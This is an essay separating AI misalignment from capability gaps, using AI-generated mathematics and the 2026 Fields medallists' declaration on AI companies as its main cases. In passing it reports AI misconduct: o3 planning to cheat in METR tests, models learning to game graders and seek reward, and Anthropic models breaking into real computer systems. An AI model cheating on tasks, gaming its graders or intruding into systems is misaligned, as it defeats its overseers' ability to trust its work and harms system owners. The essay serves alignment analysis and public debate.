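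Bensinger imagines someone who asks a superintelligence to fulfil their values, with disastrous results. A superintelligence would be smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody built this one to hate people. The remaining explanation is that it understood the wish but had other goals.

Bensinger objects that telling the machine to do what people mean won't fix this, because programmers have to write the goal before the machine is intelligent enough to interpret it. Suppose they write, "Once you are clever enough to understand what number theorists find interesting, aim for that." The machine can't yet understand the sentence, so the programmers have to give it signs to look for, and they choose "surprising" and "easy to state". Years later, the machine could write an excellent book on mathematical taste and explain exactly what the programmers got wrong.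 It would still send out digit puzzles, because nothing in its goals gives it a reason to correct the mistake.

This argument shows that understanding people doesn't logically imply caring about them, but not that an advanced AI probably won't care. In a later discussion, a critic objected that "doesn't" should have been "might not", and that the argument assumes developers write an AI's goal by hand, which isn't how they make language models.

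Bensinger did have separate reasons to expect trouble. First, intelligence is useful for almost any goal, so people with all sorts of aims will want to build it, while concern for human beings is useful for very few goals. Second, when a machine reasons badly about the physical world, the results correct it, but it is much harder to set up feedback that rewards better answers to ethical dilemmas.

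### What did GPT-4 change?

Ten years later, OpenAI's GPT-4 could discuss ethical dilemmas sensibly and usually did what its users meant rather than what they literally typed. Barnett (2023) said in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this counted against some of MIRI's older fears. He did not claim that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand people, or that GPT-4 cared about them.

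Barnett's argument was about what MIRI called value identification, producing an explicit function that gives the value of any outcome. People can consult such a function, whereas a system that only understands human values might lie about them or say nothing. Barnett thought GPT-4 was already close to an average person at telling good outcomes from bad ones, and that developers could soon use a similar model as an adequate "human value function". They would still have to make an AI care about the function's ratings.

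Barnett collected evidence that MIRI had expected value identification to be hard. In 2016 Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, he showed Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room because Mickey told it only to fill a cauldron. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI.

Barnett guessed that MIRI had expected machines to master language only shortly before they surpassed people, too late for that ability to help. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to reach GPT-4's command of language so early.

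Part of the dispute was about how to read an old story. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, describes an Outcome Pump, a device that makes some futures more likely by resetting time when others occur. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building sets the pump to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

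Some readers took this as a prediction that AI would lack common sense, and thought GPT-4 had disproved it. Yudkowsky rejected that reading in a note added in 2024. The Outcome Pump isn't an AI, and the story is about how much information a machine's *goals* would have to contain, not what a machine could predict.

He made the same distinction in his reply to Barnett. He said that he had never thought, at any point since 1996, that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what a person would give a thumbs-up. He thought the hard part was getting human values into a machine's preferences, and that the complexity of those values made it harder. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings would be useful if anyone could build the machine, but they don't address the reason nobody can.

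Barnett answered that he had never said otherwise about prediction. Another participant offered a caricature of their remaining disagreement. In it, Yudkowsky's side holds that human values are a small target, so a machine won't come to care about them by chance. Barnett's side replies that a very short instruction, "ask GPT what is good", now points to that target. Someone responded that "phone a random person and ask" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Others objected that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, while developers could build a language model into the system and have it consider every decision.

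Soares's stronger reply was that the hard part is specifying a goal that stays good when a very powerful system pursues it, not answering ethical questions as well as a person does. This is another case of Goodhart's law. A judge might agree with number theorists about every theorem published so far, yet badly overrate one that nobody has written, and a powerful search would be likely to find it. Barnett thought Soares was underrating GPT-4's grasp of morality, and asked what ordinary people could do on this problem that models wouldn't be able to do by 2028. Soares said that ordinary people couldn't directly supply such a goal either, though sufficiently careful ones might do it indirectly.

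The two sides also seemed to mean different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say they value when asked. MIRI's researchers often meant what people would value after long, well-informed reflection, which a model that predicts survey answers may predict poorly.

Better understanding can also make every goal easier to specify, including bad ones. As a toy example, suppose each extra bit (a single yes-or-no answer) in a goal's description makes training half as likely to produce that goal. For a model that knows little about the world, "what number theorists want to read" takes 60 bits to describe and "whatever the grader rewards" takes 50. For a better model, they take 20 and 10. The good goal is now much easier to describe, but the bad one is still 10 bits shorter and therefore 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. As one commenter on Barnett's post argued, what matters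 is how hard the right goal is to specify compared with the wrong ones.

Learning about people might still change that comparison. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* doubts that AIs built with current methods must end up wanting a world that people would find worthless, because their training starts with a vast amount of human-made material. A model that learns to write like people who care about each other may also pick up some of that care. Another of Barnett's commenters asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. That is a fair challenge, because few people could back up such a claim about the inside of a network.

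Models newer than GPT-4 have shown that knowledge doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. In METR's tests, for example, o3 planned to cheat even though it could tell that the user didn't intend this.

A machine's command of language can still help people control it. One participant suggested making systems reason in text that people can read, and researchers have since read models' reasoning and caught them cheating. Bensinger accepted that language models make new research possible, but thought the main problem, aiming a superintelligence at any chosen goal at all, was still unsolved.

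### Could a well-meaning system still do serious harm?

Even if developers built a system that sincerely tries to do what its operator wants, it could make mistakes. Dai argued in 2018 that some of those mistakes might be as disastrous as a wrong goal.

Dai noted that machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, or on inputs designed to fool them, and saw no reason to think that human values are more robust. A helpful AI could give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral development couldn't keep up. It could invent pleasures more addictive than any video game. In trying to improve the world, it would in effect search for things people approve of, and might find some that they approve of only by mistake. It could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, perhaps because someone asked for help with a moral question.

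Suppose a well-meaning system notices that number theorists find it hard to stop working on a good digit puzzle, so it sends them better and better ones, and they thank it each time. Five years later, hardly any of them work on primes. It is hard to tell whether the system has helped them discover what they enjoy or ruined their taste. The proof checker Lean can reject a persuasive but invalid proof, but not a persuasive argument that digit puzzles are the future of number theory.

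Shah replied that a well-motivated system would easily realise that it should help people understand their own values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they do. He was less optimistic about defending people's values against manipulation by other AIs, a task that would take great skill, but he thought that problem was further away.

Dai answered that realising one should help is much easier than helping. Dai also pointed out that a system can't tell which actions are high-impact or irreversible without some idea of what matters, because every action changes something permanently and only some of those changes are important. For example, someone who cares only about preventing suffering might think that all their resources should go into stopping the technological progress that leads to space colonisation, and that spending money on anything else is an irreversible mistake.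 A system that is slightly unsure about human values could avoid the few actions that look terrible on at least one plausible view, but a system that is very unsure could safely do almost nothing.

The number theorists' case poses a different problem for Shah's reply. No single puzzle is a high-impact action, and anyone can throw one away. The system could ask permission before each one and get it. The harm, if it is harm, comes from thousands of small steps, and the people giving permission at the end have different tastes from those who gave it at the start.

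Christiano agreed that the corruption of values was a real problem but thought it was separate from alignment and less urgent. He put the chance of AI becoming clearly superhuman within 20 years at more than a third, counting "subjective" years, which needn't match calendar years. He guessed that in those cases misalignment would destroy about 20% of the future's value. Taking the chance as a third, the expected loss is nearly 7%, or about 0.3% per year. He thought work on how society's values change might be a tenth as cost-effective as work on alignment.

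Dai considered the two risks about equally large. About 20 people then worked full-time on AI motives, so even if the corruption of values were only a tenth as serious, Dai added, two people should be working on it. Dai knew of no one who was. Christiano agreed that a ratio of ten to one was about right. Their estimates of the danger differed widely, but both implied that the field was neglecting it.

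Christiano also thought that people who wanted a safeguard already had a reasonable one, which was to reflect at their own pace, away from the pressures of a fast-changing world, and take control of their resources when they were ready. He thought the greater obstacle was that most people don't care whether their values drift. Dai drew the opposite lesson, arguing that if users don't care, designers have more influence over what happens to users' values, and a few designers are easier to persuade than all of their users.

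Kosoy doubted that a well-meaning system would always know when to ask. If it wrongly concluded that it was living in a simulation, it might also wrongly predict that its user would approve of an irreversible action. Shah accepted that this could happen in theory but said it would be quite surprising, especially in a system trained to accept correction. Kosoy's scenario was exotic, with an imagined superintelligence running the simulation, but two of the Anthropic models that attacked real computers had mistaken the internet for a simulation. Those models were also reckless, so they don't show what a well-meaning system would do, but they do show that a capable system can be badly wrong about whether its surroundings are real.

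### From poor grading to a wrong goal

A lack of understanding might also give a system the wrong goal during training. Suppose no grader can reliably tell which theorems are interesting, so developers reward proofs that Lean accepts. The system may learn to pursue accepted proofs for their own sake.

This chain starts with the grader's ignorance, which the system being trained may not share. The system might know well what number theorists like and learn that using this knowledge isn't rewarded. Bensinger's argument has the same structure, with programmers in place of the grader. Their poor understanding of human values shapes the machine's goal, and the goal doesn't change when the machine later comes to understand those values.

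Even a grader that is usually right can reward a system more for uninteresting theorems than for interesting ones. Suppose the grader gives one point to each theorem it judges interesting and none to the rest, and judges 60% of each kind correctly. An interesting theorem takes the system three hours to produce and earns an average of 0.6 points, or 0.2 an hour. A digit puzzle takes one hour, and the grader mistakes it for an interesting theorem 40% of the time, so it earns an average of 0.4 points an hour.

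| Share of theorems the grader gets right | Points per hour from interesting theorems | Points per hour from digit puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.10 |

With these numbers, training favours digit puzzles unless the grader is right more than 75% of the time. A real system could gain even more from a poor grader by learning which puzzles fool the grader most often. Graders this poor are plausible. In TASTE, the best model picked the better of two research proposals 60% of the time.

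Poor grading makes a wrong goal more likely, but not inevitable. A system rewarded for digit puzzles might only develop a narrow habit of writing them. It might start seeking reward, a tendency that became more common as o3's training went on. Or it might keep trying to please number theorists and conclude from its high scores that they love digit puzzles. In that last case it has only a capability gap, which an honest conversation with a number theorist could correct.

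### Towers to nowhere

In 2022 a mathematician on the forum LessWrong described coaxing ChatGPT into inventing a new concept, the "*n*-cohesive ring". A ring is a system of objects that one can add, subtract and multiply, such as the hours on a 32-hour clock, where 31 + 2 = 1. An hour has an inverse if it can be multiplied by some hour to give 1. A ring of this kind is *n*-cohesive if *p*ⁿ divides the number of hours with inverses, for every prime *p* that divides the number of hours on the clock. The 32-hour clock is 4-cohesive because 2 is the only prime that divides 32, and 16 hours (the odd ones) have inverses, which is 2⁴.

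The definition makes sense, and the person who found it thought a strong theorem about it might be publishable, but nobody had a reason to want one. The mathematician then imagined a far more powerful system whose only instruction is to produce true and beautiful mathematics. It publishes thousands of pages about objects it has made up, and none of them bears on any question people have asked. The post's term for preventing this is "mathematical alignment".

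One commenter saw this as little more than "a relatively easy engineering problem". If people don't like a theorem, they can throw it away and have wasted only some electricity. Developers could test whether new theorems shorten the proofs of theorems people already care about, reward the system when they do, and penalise irrelevant tangents. They could even select for good taste by giving many slightly different models a distant theorem to prove in a fixed time. Models that spent too long on useless ideas would run out of time, and developers would keep the ones that succeeded, vary those and repeat.

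Another participant thought such a test would fail where it was needed most, and gave the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Fermat claimed a proof in the seventeenth century, but mathematicians didn't find one until the 1990s, using a huge body of theory that didn't exist in his day. Suppose his contemporaries had trained AI systems to prove the theorem, and one system stopped rearranging equations and started writing about "Krull dimension", while another wrote about "fusible quasitowers". Krull dimension is now a standard idea in the kind of algebra the proof used, and the participant made up fusible quasitowers, but nobody in the seventeenth century could have known which system to reward. Graders would have had to rely on vague intuition or on how persuasive each system was, and might have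 ended up training systems to build elaborate theories that don't lead to a proof.

The engineering approach should work well for ideas that pay off within the time allowed. It helps little with ideas that take a century, but human mathematicians and their funding committees have the same trouble. The two commenters disagree about how hard mathematics is to grade. They don't obviously disagree about danger, because theorems that lead nowhere are dull but harmless.

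The commenter who expected an easy engineering problem made an exception for autonomous agents, whose mistakes people can't just throw away. That exception hardly affected mathematics in 2022, but it matters much more now that OpenAI's agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Claude models have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and broken into real computer systems. If a general-purpose model learns from its maths training that impressing the grader earns more reward than doing useful work, it may apply that lesson elsewhere, and deleting its dull theorems won't remove the lesson. Experiments in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks suggest that such lessons can spread to other tasks, although they didn't involve mathematical taste.

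### Which links hold?

Solving one problem does not necessarily solve the other. An AI could understand people without caring about them, or care about them and still fail to understand them or keep them safe.

Fixing misalignment does more to close the capability gap than the reverse. A system that is trying to help has a reason to find out what people want, so it tends to correct its own ignorance, at least where it can notice it. Understanding what people want gives a system no comparable reason to care. But poor grading pushes training towards a wrong goal when work that fools the grader is easier to produce than work people want. How often the system ends up with that goal depends on the system and its training.

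Two other links are possible, but there is little evidence for either. Learning from human writing may give models some human concern for others, and a well-meaning AI may corrupt people's values before anyone notices.

The effect therefore depends on which system developers teach to understand what people find interesting. Teaching the system that proves theorems makes it better at pleasing number theorists but doesn't improve its reasons for doing so. If they teach the grader instead, it starts to reward good work more than digit puzzles, which removes one way for a wrong goal to develop.

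## What goes wrong in public debate when both are called misalignment?

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao (2026) posted *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on his blog. It was a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The declaration is mostly about how AI companies use their systems, though a reader might expect from the title that it is about AI systems with the wrong goals.

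The medallists write that famous problems have served as "landmarks and lighthouses". Solving one was a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would discuss, simplify and eventually turn into a textbook chapter. AI companies now solve these problems to show how good their models are, and often rush to announce solutions before anyone has written them up properly, isolated the new methods or credited earlier work. The medallists fear that a growing number of "true/false" verdicts could destroy the conditions new ideas need.

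### What the medallists mean by misalignment

The declaration uses the language of alignment for three different mismatches. The main one is between two groups of people. The medallists call the goals of AI companies and those of the mathematical community "severely misaligned". A model could do exactly what OpenAI wants, and so be aligned with OpenAI in Christiano's sense, while mathematicians object to OpenAI's goals.

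Later the medallists describe a "misalignment between the outcome of the use of AI and its initial purpose". They have in mind work that trains the person who does it. Gowers, who didn't sign the declaration, gives an example from his childhood. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, beginning with cubes, and looked at the gaps between them. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, which rise by 6 each time. He discovered that if you keep taking gaps of gaps for any power, you eventually get the same number over and over. This didn't prove the theorem, but he understood the subject much better when he met it again at school or university.

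An AI assistant that gave the young Gowers a finished proof for cubes might have been sincerely trying to help, but he would have missed his discovery. The purpose of the work can be lost without anyone having a bad goal.

The medallists use "alignment" most loosely when they mention "broader alignment issues" that affect other professions and society. They seem to mean that AI may change people's ways of working so much that they forget what the work was for.

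The medallists never suggest that a model has harmful goals of its own. They don't complain about the models' taste either, and had little reason to, because the models were solving problems that mathematicians had made famous. Their warning that forgetting the purpose of mathematics "may turn the tool against the primary goal" could be misread as describing a machine that turns on its makers, but the tool they mean is problem-solving. They also think AI could speed up genuine understanding, and they expect the result to depend largely on "the decisions of the humans in control of this new technology".

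The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) had already made many of the same complaints without calling anything misaligned. It lists separate threats. AI can produce plausible but wrong proofs, and it often fails to cite the work it draws on. Mathematicians may come under pressure to use AI for its own sake. Companies announce results in press releases, and researchers may start to choose questions because a machine can handle them rather than because they matter. The declaration also makes separate recommendations to mathematicians, their organisations, policymakers and companies, so it is clear who should do what.

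The Leiden group spent eight months on its text, with extensive feedback from other mathematicians. The medallists' declaration came out of a week of discussions, and Tao called it unfortunate that they hadn't had time to consult more widely.

### What do mathematicians want?

You can only say that two sets of goals are misaligned if you know what both are. The medallists describe the primary goal of mathematics as "conceptual understanding and insight", and several replies questioned whether mathematicians agree with that, or act as if they do.

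Gowers didn't sign mainly because many mathematicians, including him, care about solving problems at least partly for its own sake, and he didn't want to tell them that their temperament was wrong. He agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and worries, among other things, that the argument over it will bitterly divide mathematicians. If he is right about the range of attitudes, the conflict with the companies is sharper for some mathematicians than for others. Gowers has had early access to some of OpenAI's models but says the company has never paid him.

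In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that standards of understanding change. Geometric constructions gave way to algebra, and later to proofs that relied on computers. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians also use theorems they haven't fully understood. Nguyen therefore sees a machine-checked proof as another tool for mathematicians.

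He compares famous problems to the problem of finding longitude, which once attracted enormous effort and large rewards. Satellites now determine longitude, and nobody misses the old difficulty. The comparison suits people who mainly want the answer, as a ship's navigator does, but it fits the Riemann hypothesis less well because mathematicians had hoped for ideas they could use elsewhere. It also doesn't address the complaint about rushed announcements and missing credit, which would stand even if everyone adopted Nguyen's view of understanding.

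Other critics doubted that mathematicians pursue the goal they profess. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agreed with the medallists about the companies but brought the same charge against mathematics. Lior Pachter, who writes about computational biology and worked in Berkeley's mathematics department for 18 years, answered the medallists' statement that they nurture students and ideas "with great care" by describing the lives of people whose work matters to the study of equations like Navier–Stokes. Juliusz Schauder, shut out of university posts by antisemitism, taught at a high school while doing serious research. He later sought an invitation to Princeton to escape the Nazis, but was refused, and they killed him. Karen Uhlenbeck, who in 2019 became the first woman to win the Abel Prize, heard early in her career that "people did not hire women".

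These cases show that mathematicians have treated some of their colleagues terribly. They are weaker evidence about the field's goals, since prejudiced mathematicians can want to understand mathematics and still drive away people who would have helped.

In *Disgusted by AI?* (2026), Marcus Zibrowius, a professor in Düsseldorf, points out that mathematicians can get a job by proving a theorem first, while explaining it well gets them applause. He asks his colleagues when they last applied for a grant to find a proof of a known result that is easier to follow. An eminent mathematician told him about working through the summer holidays to publish a construction that an AI model had produced, because anyone else who asked the model would get the same answer. Zibrowius concludes that AI companies "are playing to our rules".

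The mathematician Collas (2026) also calls theorems and proofs a residue of mathematical work. If he and Zibrowius are right, the companies are well aligned with what mathematicians reward but not with what mathematicians say they value.

Zibrowius's argument explains the companies' behaviour better than it excuses it. A postdoc has to pursue theorems under the existing rules to get a job in a mathematics department, but OpenAI doesn't have that reason, and the Leiden group had told companies in June what mathematicians wanted from them.

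M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, responded "Well, of course" to the claim that companies don't share the field's goals, also on Proofs and Prompts. Companies have commercial objectives, and he thought the complaint made mathematicians look naive, particularly as Tao had spent years encouraging them to engage with AI. He also thought the medallists had wasted a chance to change how universities and journals judge people.

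In the medallists' defence, it isn't naive to protest when a partner changes its behaviour. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months before the declaration. In the week of the declaration, Tao wrote that the situation had since got much worse, with companies racing to build powerful autonomous AI "regardless of their actual value to society".

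Doğan is right, though, that a protest doesn't give a company a reason to change back. For example, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), a group of mathematicians launched in September, objected the day after OpenAI's October release. According to AHM (2026), OpenAI claimed legitimacy from an advisory group of mathematicians, but that group's first statement had opened by saying that leading AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models.

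### Does poor taste make an AI dangerous?

None of these replies accuses a model of wanting to hurt anyone. But if people use one word for a dull theorem, a rushed announcement and a machine with harmful goals, it is easy to slide from one to another. For example, somebody might argue like this:

1. The system gives number theorists theorems they don't find interesting.
2. So it doesn't share their values.
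3. A powerful system that doesn't share people's values is dangerous.
4. So the system will be dangerous if it becomes powerful.

The medallists don't argue this way. The Quanta column came closer, since it treated machines' inability to work out what people want as the source of an existential risk.

The second step is ambiguous, because "doesn't share their values" can mean that the system doesn't know what number theorists like or that it doesn't care. Ignorance is enough to explain the dull theorems, but the third step is most convincing if the system doesn't care. The system may also have known and cared, but produced dull theorems because somebody asked it for digit puzzles.

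A dull theorem is still a little evidence of a wrong goal. Suppose 10% of systems have one, and those systems return a dull theorem 80% of the time. The other 90% mean well but have poor taste, and return one 60% of the time. After seeing one dull theorem, you should put the chance of a wrong goal at

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.13

So the chance rises from 10% to about 13%. The wrong goal might only be to get a high score for short proofs, which is very different from a goal that threatens anybody.

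A more careful version of the argument is that if developers can't reward interesting theorems because no grader can recognise them, they may have similar trouble rewarding honesty or caution. That is a good reason to worry about how they train their systems, but it applies just as much to a system from the same company that happens to produce interesting theorems.

Ignorance can be dangerous too. An AI agent running a power grid could burn out a line if it doesn't know enough about power lines. But its ability to judge what people find interesting in number theory hardly matters for that job.

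### Does poor taste make it harmless?

People also draw the opposite conclusion, as Loosemore did in replying to early warnings about AI. Applied to mathematics, the argument is that a system that can't tell a deep theorem from a digit puzzle doesn't understand people, and therefore can't do them much harm.

Both premises are weak. An AI system can have one ability but lack another that usually accompanies it in people. Language models have settled questions that mathematicians couldn't answer for decades, yet Idrissi still finds them poor at explaining an argument. Many kinds of harm also require little understanding of what people enjoy. A better sense of mathematical beauty wouldn't have made it any easier for Claude Mythos 5 to break into a company's database.

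The argument has some merit where harm depends on understanding people. A system that can't predict what its readers like will probably be worse at flattering or manipulating them. But one would first have to show that the system lacks this ability, and its dull theorems don't show whether it lacked the ability or just didn't use it.

### Would good taste make it safe?

Suppose an AI system chooses its own problem, proves a beautiful theorem and explains it so well that number theorists pass the paper around. It evidently knows a good deal about what they like. This doesn't show that it wants what they want, or that they can trust it with more important things. Some readers came close to this mistake when they took GPT-4's grasp of common sense as an answer to Yudkowsky's story about the Outcome Pump.

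An AI can know what people want without wanting it too, as Bensinger argued in "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care." A system that only wanted a high score might have written the same paper.

Taste in mathematics is also a small part of what people care about. The mathematicians who kept Schauder out of university posts may have had excellent taste in theorems, but they still treated a colleague badly. There is little reason to expect that good taste would make a machine treat people decently.

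If the system has shown good taste but later starts sending digit puzzles, people can be fairly sure it isn't because it never learned what number theorists like, and they should look for another cause.

### Does a company's behaviour show what its models want?

Journalists sometimes write "AI" when they mean the companies that make it. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, an article about the Leiden Declaration, says that "the goals of humans and AI in math aren't always the same". The rest of the sentence compares mathematicians, who look for questions that might lead to new techniques, with tech companies, which may prefer questions that show off their models. "AI" is probably shorthand here, and the comparison is clear enough, but someone who remembers only the first half of the sentence will think that AI systems have their own goals in mathematics.

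The inference is that a company wants to win a race for publicity, its models take on its goals, and so its models want to win the race too. But companies can't reliably pass their goals on to their models. Anthropic didn't want its models to break into other people's computers, and they did it anyway.

A model's good intentions cannot prevent its owner from behaving badly. AHM called OpenAI's release of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power". If it was, the power was OpenAI's, since even a model that would have preferred to write one clear paper could not have stopped the release.

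Company conduct is still relevant, because companies choose what to reward their models for. A company in a hurry to prove famous theorems may reward little else, which is a reason to examine its models more closely. But the models need examining however the company behaves.

### Which remedy fits which complaint?

People who misdiagnose a failure are likely to choose the wrong remedy. The table lists four explanations for a dull or unreadable theorem and what might help with each.

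| What went wrong | What might help | What probably wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| The system doesn't know what number theorists like | Examples, explanations and feedback from number theorists | Slower announcements by the company |
| The system knows but pursues a score | Better grading, different training goals, monitoring | More examples of good theorems for the system |
| The company asks for the wrong thing or publishes carelessly | Publication standards, independent funding, regulation | A model with better taste that has no say in either |
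| Mathematicians reward the wrong thing | Different criteria for jobs, grants and prizes | Rules that apply only to companies |

Mathematicians' papers have tended to omit what may be the most useful information for closing a capability gap. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao advises mathematicians to tell the story of a result, including what they tried and what didn't work. He says mathematicians used to rely on outcomes alone, which was fine until somebody found a way to automate outcomes without the process. Such stories would help human readers and might also teach a model why people care about a result.

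This remedy could conflict with another demand from the Leiden group of mathematicians, that companies get authors' consent before training on their work. A company that wants to improve its model's taste would then need the cooperation of the people it has annoyed, which might be a good thing.

If the system has a wrong goal, developers have to improve the grading or change what they reward, then check whether the system behaves the same way when its inputs suggest nobody is grading.

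Most of the measures mathematicians have proposed would make sense even if every model could judge perfectly what people find interesting and had good goals. The Leiden group wants mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take responsibility for what they publish and make a serious effort to find the people whose ideas a model has used. It suggests that professional organisations might require a human description of the central arguments in any proof that a machine finds. It also asks for research laboratories that don't depend on industry money, public computing facilities and regulation of AI companies. AHM goes further and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

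Not everyone thinks the Leiden rules fit the problem. In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman agrees with much of what the group values but finds its recommendations aimed more at preserving the culture of mathematics than its values. According to siliconreckoner, in *mathematics is not rational really*, Gowers objects to the rule that only humans can be authors, because an AI might one day find problems in the literature and solve them by itself. The rule ensures that a person answers for any mistakes, but it does less to ensure that anyone understands the proof, since people can put their names to papers they can't follow.

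Doğan and Zibrowius point towards changing what the field rewards, and Tao has since taken up that remedy. Lausson (2026), in *Les mathématiques sont infinies*, reports that Tao called for "maths 2.0" at Harvard in mid-November. He wants mathematicians to judge each other at the blackboard instead of by the number of problems they solve. Daniel Litt, who imagined the library of all possible proofs, also thinks a lot depends on institutions. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), he describes a gloomy future in which AI is better than people at mathematics but human understanding stalls because of the way universities and journals work. He expects mathematicians to avoid this future, but thinks it could well be the default if academic mathematics doesn't adapt.

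This remedy might also affect companies. A company that solves a famous problem wins admiration partly because mathematicians have taught other people to admire such solutions. If mathematicians admired good explanations more, companies would gain less from announcing answers without them.

But companies have another reason to keep proving theorems. As the Leiden group explains, automatic checking lets them generate vast numbers of problems and use the results to train general-purpose models. They would want to do this even if the proofs impressed nobody, so new prize criteria might change what companies announce without much changing how they train their models.

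### The case for the broad word

Suppose a doctoral student has spent three years on a problem, and the solution appears among hundreds of AI-generated results. The model may have had no information that anyone was working on the problem, it may have been optimizing for a score, or it may have been following instructions from a company that didn't ask whether anyone was working on it. In each case, the student needs a new thesis and has good reason to say that AI isn't serving mathematicians.

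tasmin, in *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, argues from consequences like these. The essay's case against using language models in mathematics is that they contribute to a social environment that degrades human understanding and gives people less reason to pursue it. If that is true, it would be true of perfectly well-meaning models. Someone who restricts "misalignment" to the goals of machines has no place for this complaint, and a company could truthfully announce that its model is aligned while the model's use wrecks a profession.

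Outsiders also can't easily find out what a model's goals are. Even Anthropic, with full access to its own models, got this partly wrong in its first account of the July break-ins. Anyone can see what a company publishes, and people shouldn't have to prove a machine's motives before objecting to what it does to their work.

The medallists' usage is also ordinary English. People say that two organisations' aims are out of alignment without thinking of computers. The two cases are also similar. *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explained the declaration by saying that a measure of how well people understand mathematics may become a target for machines to optimise. A company that treats solved problems as the measure of progress makes the same mistake as a training program that rewards every accepted proof, and having independent people judge the results helps in both cases.

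These are good reasons to let people use "misalignment" broadly, but preventing a problem requires a more specific diagnosis. The student can show that something went wrong without knowing why. Anyone who wants to protect the next student has to know whether to retrain a model, change a company's publication policy or change how universities award doctorates.

Most of the confusion would disappear if people named both parties whose goals differ. "OpenAI's goals are misaligned with number theorists' goals" is clear even though it uses "misaligned" broadly, while "AI is misaligned with mathematics" could mean many things. The medallists' central sentence meets this standard, but their title doesn't. The newspaper Le Monde avoided the problem in the headline of its French version by saying that the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians diverge profoundly.

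### Has the confusion misled anyone?

Several other headlines were less careful than Le Monde's. Howlett's article in Scientific American ran under a headline about an "AI invasion", though the text correctly describes a conflict with AI companies' goals. *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, announced a clash between AI and the aims of mathematics, but its first sentence attributed the clash to companies. The least careful headline was on a Guangdong news site. In 黎 (2026), *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合发出警告*, the headline describes the medallists as warning that AI is ruining mathematics and doesn't mention companies.

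Translation can bring back the technical meaning. In *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, the Korean journalist 정 (2026) translated the title as a serious "alignment failure" of AI, using the Korean term for AI alignment, although the article describes criticism of companies. It also quotes Park Han-woo, a dean at Yeungnam University, as saying that the declaration isn't really anti-AI, presumably because he thought some readers would take it that way. 凤凰网, by contrast, chose a Chinese word that roughly means "out of position", which doesn't suggest anything about a machine's goals.

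Even Nguyen, who works on AI for a living, blurred the distinction by summing up the declaration as the medallists' "objections to AI". Doğan and Pachter both understood that it was about companies, and nobody in this exchange took it to mean that models had harmful goals. Some people keep the two subjects apart. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, joined OpenAI's safety team and tries to direct others into AI safety. He is also pessimistic about the future of mathematics as a profession, but treats that as an additional worry.

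In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), Michael Harris, a Columbia mathematician who helped write the Leiden Declaration, shares what he reports is a widespread worry that the media repeat companies' publicity uncritically and so give a false picture of what mathematics is for. If he is right, people may be coming to believe that mathematics consists of solving famous problems. That would lead them to overrate AI's achievements, but it wouldn't make them think the systems were malevolent.

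This is weak evidence that the confusion has misled the public. The handful of headlines shows that editors replace "AI companies" with "AI", which also saves space, but they don't show what readers concluded. To test this, researchers could give one group an article that says AI companies' goals conflict with mathematicians' goals, and another group the same article with "AI" in place of "AI companies". They could then ask both groups whether they think AI systems want to harm people, and whether they would rather see companies regulated or models retrained.

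The case that the confusion has misled policymakers is even weaker. The Leiden group advises them to consult experts instead of relying on press releases about mathematical results, but it is concerned that companies exaggerate what their products can do. A law or official proposal would be evidence of the confusion if it tried to fix the wrong problem, for example by requiring companies to teach their models mathematical taste to prevent an AI takeover.
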